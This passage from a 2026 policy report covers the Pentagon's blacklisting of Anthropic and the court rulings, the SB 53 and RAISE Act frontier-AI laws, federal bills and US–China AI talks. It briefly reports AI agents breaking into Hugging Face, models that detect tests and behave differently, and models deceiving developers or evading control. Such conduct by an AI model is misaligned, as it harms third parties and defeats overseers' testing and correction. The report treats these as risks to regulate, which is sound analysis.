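| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
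| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days. The ban also covers suppliers, so a company can't include Claude in a targeting system it builds for the Pentagon.

Hegseth's announcement had gone much further, but the government's lawyers backed away from it in court. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for their other customers under the older law. It said they could even use Claude under an ordinary licence to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

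Many companies will probably avoid Anthropic more than the law requires. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company that depends on Pentagon contracts has little reason to risk them for one AI model when it can buy a similar one elsewhere. Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

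Civilian agencies dropped Claude within days of Trump's order. The Treasury and the State Department stopped using it, and the National Nuclear Security Administration sent Anthropic stop-work orders. It is unclear whether these orders interrupted the agency's testing of Claude for nuclear risks. If they did, the government lost some of its best safety work because of a dispute over contract terms.

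### The California ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the first designation in March and struck it down in August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand, and gone beyond what the procurement law allows.

The government's whole written case was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also wrote that the model might contain backdoors and could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data.

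These technical claims did not hold up. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon, the model doesn't change and the company can't access it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before using it. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining argument was about "trust", and its reasons for distrusting Anthropic were largely that the company had criticised it in public.

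Officials also didn't behave as if they feared sabotage. The morning after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael messaged Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here". In April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. But she objected to measures that went far beyond ending a contract, including the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with the company.

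### The appeals ruling

Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court for the District of Columbia. In April, three of its judges refused to pause the second designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage military procurement during an active conflict.

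Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains, they held that "manipulate" does not require a bad motive. A supplier manipulates a product if it controls how the product works so as to deny the customer some function. The judges had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

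Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the Pentagon can't rely on models "trapped in amber" and will need new versions of Claude, each shaped by Anthropic's training. On this view, Anthropic could train the next version to refuse a task, even without a backdoor.

The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. It agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Lin had found that the government was punishing criticism. The evidence for her view is fairly strong, because Michael himself listed Anthropic's hostility "through the press" among the reasons the risk had increased.

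Katsas and Rao held that urgency justified acting without advance notice and hearing from Anthropic afterwards. They also thought any error under the 2018 law was harmless, because the company later got to respond and Hegseth turned it down in June. The second argument is less convincing, because Hegseth had already told the public "This decision is final", so an earlier hearing would probably have been worth more than a later one.

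Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only subversive acts done by deception. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and written them into a contract. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

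The wording partly supports each side. The 2018 law applies to "any person," which helps the majority, since the older law covers only adversaries. But software suppliers routinely restrict what customers may do with their products. If enforcing an openly stated restriction counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could call many of them security risks, and it is hard to believe that Congress intended this. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar objection in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

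The appeals ruling leaves Lin's ruling intact, and the majority said they had "no quarrel" with her reading of the narrower law. Anthropic has therefore won against one designation but remains bound by the other.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

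### The case against a supplier's veto

The government has a serious argument for refusing Anthropic's limits, based on democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can ban a weapon or a surveillance programme, but neither can dismiss Amodei. The "all lawful uses" standard leaves every existing law in place. On this view, a company that thinks the law is too permissive should lobby Congress rather than write its own rules for the military.

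Commanders also need to know that their tools will work. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a limit. If missiles were heading for an American base, there might be no time to call. Michael was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but an officer could reasonably wonder whether it would object to the next one.

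The limits might also grow. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). If every AI supplier drew its own lines, planners would have to check each operation against several companies' terms. Testing might not reveal whether a new version of a model would refuse a task, because some models detect tests and behave differently during them.

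Finally, cancelling the Pentagon's contract would not have removed Claude, because contractors could have brought it back inside their products. Katsas and Rao accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than examine every contractor's use of the model. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, argues similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier of essential AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

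These are good reasons to buy AI from another company, which Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon do, but weaker reasons to call Anthropic a security risk. The Pentagon could have written a rule that no contractor may supply AI with restrictions on lawful military use. That rule would have applied to every developer without implying a risk of sabotage.

The argument from democracy also applies better to the limit on mass surveillance than to the one on autonomous weapons. Elected officials have a strong claim to decide whether to allow mass surveillance, because that is a political choice. But whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer is partly a technical question, and Anthropic knows more about Claude's failures than the Pentagon does. Anthropic can warn that Claude isn't reliable enough for this use without trying to command the military.

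### Pressure on a company's own safeguards

The case shows that the US government can put heavy pressure on a leading developer without any AI law. The government closed most of the federal market to Anthropic in about a week, using powers that Congress had intended for use against saboteurs.

Anthropic could resist in ways that Chinese technology companies hardly could in 2020–2022. Alibaba waived its right to a hearing, while Anthropic published its refusal, sued in two courts and won in one. The lawsuits also made Michael's memo and emails public, so outsiders could judge his reasons. Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting it, as did 149 former judges. Anthropic lost business but kept its two limits.

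The courts, however, were a slow and partial check. The exclusion under the 2018 law has been in force since March, and the appeals court has twice declined to lift it. Such deference could be useful against catastrophic risk, because judges who defer to the Pentagon over a contract dispute would probably also defer to officials who had evidence that a model could help start a pandemic. But both laws control only what the government buys, so neither would let it keep such a model from the public.

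The Pentagon used this power to remove safeguards that a company had set for itself, so the case is evidence of the government's capacity to regulate AI companies but little evidence that officials are paying attention to catastrophic risk. At least one of the safeguards addressed a real safety problem, because an unreliable AI system that chooses whom to kill could make lethal mistakes faster than people could correct them.

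Anthropic told the Pentagon what it thought its model could not safely do, and Michael counted the company's public criticism and its executive's questions as signs of danger. Competitors with similar doubts about their own models now have a commercial reason to keep them private. If they do, the government will know less about the systems it depends on.

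## State laws and the bills before Congress

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic has given other AI developers a reason to keep doubts about their own models private. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish some of those doubts. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. These two laws are the main binding US rules written for catastrophic risk. Congress has passed nothing similar, though some members have recently proposed rules much stricter than either state's.

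### Who has to comply with SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Biden's 2023 order used the same figure. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company can't stay under the threshold by dividing training into stages.

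Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with less revenue that trained an equally powerful model on investors' money would only have to publish a short report at release and tell the state about serious incidents. The penalty clause doesn't cover such a start-up.

The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model has to do this in one of three ways:

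- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Information that anyone could find in a similar form elsewhere doesn't count. This exclusion makes sense for a chatbot that repeats a virology textbook, but it is harder to apply to one that combines forty scattered papers into a working protocol. Combining them may be the step an amateur couldn't manage alone.

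### The published framework

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the thresholds at which the company considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also address risks from the company's internal use of its models, which China's filing procedure does not cover.

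The company chooses its own thresholds, and the act gives no official the power to stop a release. A company that breaks its published framework breaks the law, but it can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer whose new model crossed a threshold could therefore raise the threshold and explain why.

A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new frontier model. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

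### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The law defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring counts even if nobody is injured, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents apparently injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so it is doubtful that this law would require the company to report a similar episode. This is a serious gap, because near misses are the way to learn about loss of control with the least harm.

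The whistleblower clauses protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Employees in other roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their superiors. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to employees who use it.

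The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that training GPT-6 will likely cost $25 billion to $75 billion. A single fine would be at most 0.004 per cent of that. Bad publicity probably deters a company like OpenAI more than the fine does.

The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so the Pentagon could write contract terms that exempt a supplier from parts of the law.

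### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling it back after technology companies lobbied, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025). She signed the original that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, which they did in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the original would have given the state's attorney general access to unredacted safety plans.

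The amended act has the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53 and requires an identical framework, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out. The main differences, set out in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), concern enforcement:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
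|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Can the agency write further rules? | Only to accept equivalent federal reporting standards | Yes, broadly |
| Do developers pay for the oversight? | No | Yes, the large ones share the office's costs |
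| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million at first, up to $3 million for later violations |

New York's version is probably stronger. Its financial regulator has enforced cybersecurity rules for almost a decade, and the levy on developers should help it hire. California's SB 53 creates no specialist AI office and sets no staffing level for the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly prepares for earthquakes, fires and floods.

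It is too early to judge how well either law works. New York can't enforce its act until January 2027. In California, incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the first anonymised summary isn't due until 1 January 2027, so outsiders have had no official count of incidents during the law's first year. A penalty case would be easier to see, because the attorney general must bring it in court.

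### Attempts to override the states

Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws before either of these took effect. In mid-2025 a budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how a Senate committee rewrote it to require states to comply if they wanted certain federal money for broadband. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the moratorium.

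President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine considered the California and New York laws prime targets. But an executive order can't cancel a state law. Because there is no federal statute on frontier AI for SB 53 to contradict, a Justice Department lawsuit would have to rely on a constitutional argument, for example that California is unduly burdening trade between states. Such a case is harder to win than one based on an act of Congress.

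Congress came closer to such an act in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could override three state laws on frontier developers.

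The draft would have given CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, a basis in statute. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of a critical incident didn't require anyone to have been harmed, so it could have covered near misses that the state laws miss. However, the definition left out models that deceive their developers. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that its sweeping override made it worse than nothing as written.

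The sponsors turned the draft's frontier rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that this took only seven weeks. The bill also narrowed the override. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, the override applied to new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, while states generally kept their authority over how people use AI.

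By December the override of state laws had disappeared from the leading proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* and find that none would displace stronger state laws. They call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Trump's order remains in force, so the states can still expect lawsuits.

### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE

All three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

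| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| What a model must satisfy | No binding federal safety standards | A licensing process | Safety standards set by the government |
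| How the government can block a model | By acting against a dangerous one | By withholding the approval that every covered release needs | The commerce secretary can block a release, or issue an emergency order to halt |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

MONITOR is closest to China's filing procedure, since a company would have to wait for permission before every covered release. But MONITOR is aimed at dangerous capabilities, while China's filing tests concentrate on content. FRONTIER would leave companies more freedom and rely on the government to step in when something looks wrong.

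SAFE is the most ambitious because its evaluators would test models before companies use them internally as well as before release. This requirement might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which began during internal testing, but officials inside the company would have learned of it quickly and could have ordered a halt.

CAISI could also require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which models design their successors without people checking the work. They consider SAFE the first bill to address that danger directly.

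SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network while trying to finish another task, the hospital could sue the developer, and it would be no defense that nobody had told the agent to break in. If victims don't have to prove carelessness either, the rule would be stricter than the fault standard that China's Supreme People's Court chose in September. Liability rules are hard to draft well. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting in June on an earlier blueprint for federal rules, argued that liability for severe harm would attach consequences to a developer's other duties, but that the blueprint hadn't turned it into a usable standard.

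SAFE would also impose civil penalties and serve as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The sponsors released the draft text on 2 December but have not yet introduced it as a bill.

The bill's biggest weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the delayed measures would not start until the summer of 2028, and several generations of models could come out in between.

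### Who should run the tests?

The choice between government and private evaluators is important. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private verifiers. It contends that adequate safety tests don't exist yet, and that a market for verification would draw investment and talent into inventing them. At present the best independent work comes from a few small organisations that depend on whatever access they can negotiate.

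The Institute for Security and Technology replies that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently. Private verifiers have a conflict of interest if the developers choose and pay them, since a strict verifier may lose customers.

Government testing seems better for weapons risks, where evaluators need classified knowledge, and less prone to conflicts of interest. But it would work only if Congress funded it. The institute warns that a testing requirement will be effective only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. With $10 million a year, CAISI could hardly place teams inside five companies and also write safety standards. An underfunded SAFE Act might delay models without examining them properly.

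### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic had been circulating its own federal bill among lawmakers when Politico published it on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the bill, evaluators would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

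In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argues that it could forestall stronger regulation and would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. In June, for example, the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 took effect without a judge's approval.

Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved, because the government never published evidence that the bypass behind that order was dangerous. A court hearing would protect companies from officials who panic or hold a grudge. But the word "imminent" could prevent officials from stopping a dangerous release. If a developer planned to publish the weights of a model that gives excellent advice on growing viruses, an attack might still be a year away, so a judge could easily find that the risk isn't imminent.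 After publication, nobody could recall the model. A bill could keep the hearing and drop that word, or let officials halt a release for a few weeks while the court decides.

### Why Congress has passed nothing

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The day FRONTIER appeared, House members also unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In the Senate, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed party leaders in September to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

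One obstacle is political spending. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It named Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, as its first target. Such a fund can frighten lawmakers in close races even if it doesn't defeat them.

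The industry isn't united, however. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safeguards. It also backed SB 53, which the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Hashim and colleagues cite a forecast that the AI industry will spend far more on the 2028 election than it did on the 2026 midterms.

The parties also disagree about overriding state laws. Many Republicans have wanted one national standard to replace them. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the July FRONTIER Act would avoid a "patchwork", according to the bill's summary. Most Democrats won't give up state protections for a weak federal rule. Trahan's revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor of it, though the two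 are still talking. He may have other reasons for not sponsoring it, but it looks as if the parties' July compromise has broken down.

Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, according to Hashim and colleagues, which should help. But Trump wants a light national standard that displaces state AI laws, and none of the three proposals would create one. If he vetoed one of them, Congress could enact it only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and a bill with one Republican sponsor is far from having that support.

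### Would safety rules lose the race with China?

Opponents of regulation often warn that it would let China overtake the United States. The Astral Codex Ten essay estimates that a company could test a model for dangerous capabilities for about $25 million, or 0.1 per cent of the cost of a $25 billion training run. People at AI companies told the author that delays and staff time would bring the total to about 1 per cent, and stricter rules such as outside audits might add another 1 per cent. If American developers start with ten times China's computing power, these costs would reduce their effective advantage to about 9.8 times. Selling advanced chips to China would reduce their lead far more.

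Even if this rough estimate is off by a factor of five, the race is a poor reason to oppose laws like SB 53. The essay doesn't settle the question for SAFE, because limiting how fast capabilities grow would affect the race differently. A 30-day review would use up a small part of America's lead of four to eight months, while a six-month halt could eliminate it if Chinese companies carried on. Officials could still decide that a dangerous model justified the loss, but that decision would be much easier if China had agreed to similar limits.

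### What the public wants

Most Americans seem willing to accept some delay in AI development. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while only 9 per cent preferred faster development with fewer rules. Hashim and colleagues cite a more recent poll for Transformer, which found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown.

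These polls show that a politician could support regulation without offending most voters, but they are weaker evidence that voters support any particular bill. People who worry about AI may be thinking of their jobs, their children's chatbots or a nearby data centre, and someone who wants "rules" may have no view on whether the Commerce Department should license models. Public opinion also has less effect on Congress when few people choose a candidate because of the issue, while a company with billions at stake will follow every amendment.

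### The danger of aiming badly

Some objections to early federal rules don't depend on China or on industry money. A threshold such as 10²⁶ calculations can go out of date as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, so a dangerous model could fall outside the law. Lawmakers also tend to write rules for the latest scare. This year's was hacking, the only danger that the benchmark in Trump's June order covers. And if nobody can yet say how much testing is enough, a mandatory safety standard may give the public false confidence.

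These are good reasons to write a law that regulators can update, as California has started to do by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend changes to the act's definitions every year. They are weaker reasons to wait, because a state or federal agency doesn't need a perfect test to require companies to report escapes, protect whistleblowers and let outsiders check their work. Several years of honest incident reports would also help regulators decide what the stricter rules should target.

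## The US–China talks on AI

An AI model that helped someone start a pandemic would threaten both China and the United States, whichever country had built it. The two governments have discussed such dangers since 2024, but so far they have put very little about catastrophic risk in joint texts. Such texts are a stricter test of official attention than speeches, because each government knows the other may later hold it to the wording.

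| Meeting | Who led | What both governments put in writing | What only one side reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | US: National Security Council and State Department officials. China: the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania | No joint statement | Each side's complaints about the other |
| Lima, November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | – |
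| Beijing, May 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi | Nothing on AI | China announced a dialogue between governments. A US official said its aim was to keep powerful models from non-state groups |
| Washington, September 2026 | Trump and Xi, after talks between trade and finance officials | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" |
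| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | No written terms on AI reported | US officials reported an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions |

### Geneva and Lima

China was reluctant to hold talks at first. A former Biden official recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing's initial response was "essentially a cold shoulder", partly because it resented American export controls. It agreed to them after realising that other countries expected the two powers to lead, and that it had little to lose by talking.

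The Geneva meeting ended without a joint statement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In their separate summaries, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In June 2026 the Asia Society analysts still considered this the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI. Neither government can check whether the other is complying, and the statement doesn't cover AI systems that warn of an attack or recommend a response. But unlike the 2026 texts, it names a specific catastrophe and a specific limit.

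The Geneva channel ended after the change of president in January 2025. The Trump administration at first dismissed AI safety altogether, and the State Department post whose holder had helped lead the American delegation disappeared. The Asia Society analysts mostly blame staffing, because the diplomats and White House officials who ran the talks had neither technical expertise in frontier models nor authority over them. The new president's lack of interest seems a simpler explanation. Still, if a permanent agency such as CAISI had been running technical exchanges, some might have continued quietly until he changed his mind.

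### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and renewed access to the Chinese market for more than 400 beef facilities. The summary doesn't mention AI. China's foreign ministry announced an AI dialogue on 19 May, in a statement carried by Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The statement doesn't mention any risk.

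American officials said more in interviews. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue*. He said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", such as terrorist groups. He expected them to start within four to eight weeks, but by July officials were planning them for September, with Bessent leading the US side (Quartz, 2026).

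Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the meeting's trade agenda in three paragraphs and reports in one final sentence that the teams also discussed AI.

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, and this time both governments published the result. The American text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), sets up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for "SI incidents", with another exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the Chinese version beside it. The two match almost word for word, except that the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, although the White House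 had said the leaders agreed on the new term "Super Intelligence".

Neither text defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or names an agency to receive reports. Greer said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments", according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026).

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

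### What each side says about the dangers

Xi talks about the risk of losing control of AI more than Trump does. At the White House in September, Xi called for AI to stay "under human control" while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi asked for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

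Several Chinese scholars have been more specific than Xi. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants the two countries to assess the danger of losing control of AI agents, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University suggests exchanging incident reports and methods for testing models. But the dialogue's founding text mentions only "risks", so Xi hasn't yet turned his warnings into a written commitment with the United States.

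The two sides are closest on misuse. Bessent and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua both worry about non-state actors, and Xiao warns that AI could give such groups new means of attack in hacking and biology. Hacking is much harder for the governments to discuss, because each suspects the other of doing it. The United States accuses China of breaking into its critical infrastructure and stealing trade secrets. An American expert who explained how to detect an AI-driven attack might help China's hackers avoid detection.

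Biological weapons may be an easier topic to start with, because neither government wants a terrorist group to have them and the US Energy Department has already tested AI models for weapons risks under classified conditions. The Asia Society analysts think chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the most workable early agenda.

Bessent's version of the Shenzhen agreement covers all military decisions, while the Lima statement covers only nuclear ones. The Shenzhen agreement is also vaguer, since a person could be "involved" by approving a list of 500 targets in a minute. Many air-defence systems already fire faster than a person could approve each shot. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

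The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons is another reason for doubt. If the Shenzhen agreement means what Bessent said, Trump has promised Xi something close to what the Defense Department would not promise Anthropic, an American supplier. A published order to the armed forces would be much better evidence that policy had changed than a television interview.

### Who would answer the call?

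The gap between expertise and authority is a practical problem for the new channel. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into Alibaba's servers instead, Chinese officials would have had to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack by the National Security Agency. Xiao warns of this kind of misreading.

A call from Bessent to He Lifeng would reach someone senior, but neither man could judge the technical evidence. They would need experts who could compare server logs and who trusted one another's accounts. CAISI could probably supply such experts for the US. CnAISDA, its supposed Chinese counterpart, would have to borrow them from its member institutions, and one of the strongest, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist. The Asia Society analysts also report that American officials, including CAISI's, have not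 engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers.

The choice of negotiators has made this worse. Sheehan reports that a vice minister of finance, Liao Min, helped Bessent set up the dialogue, although the finance ministry has little to do with AI policy. He Lifeng also handles trade and finance, and neither man can simply order the CAC or the security services to share what they know.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) draw a similar lesson from Geneva and want both countries to pair senior officials with technical experts. Without this pairing, the teams could easily spend their meetings on definitions. For example, Chinese researchers argue that assessing a model's safety requires access to it. Officials in Washington may take this as a request for American technology.

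A hotline can also fail for political reasons. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, the US defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel, a former US diplomat who has seen many such arrangements fail, recounts this in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* as a warning for the AI channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the governments need a habit of talking before an emergency.

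### What does China want?

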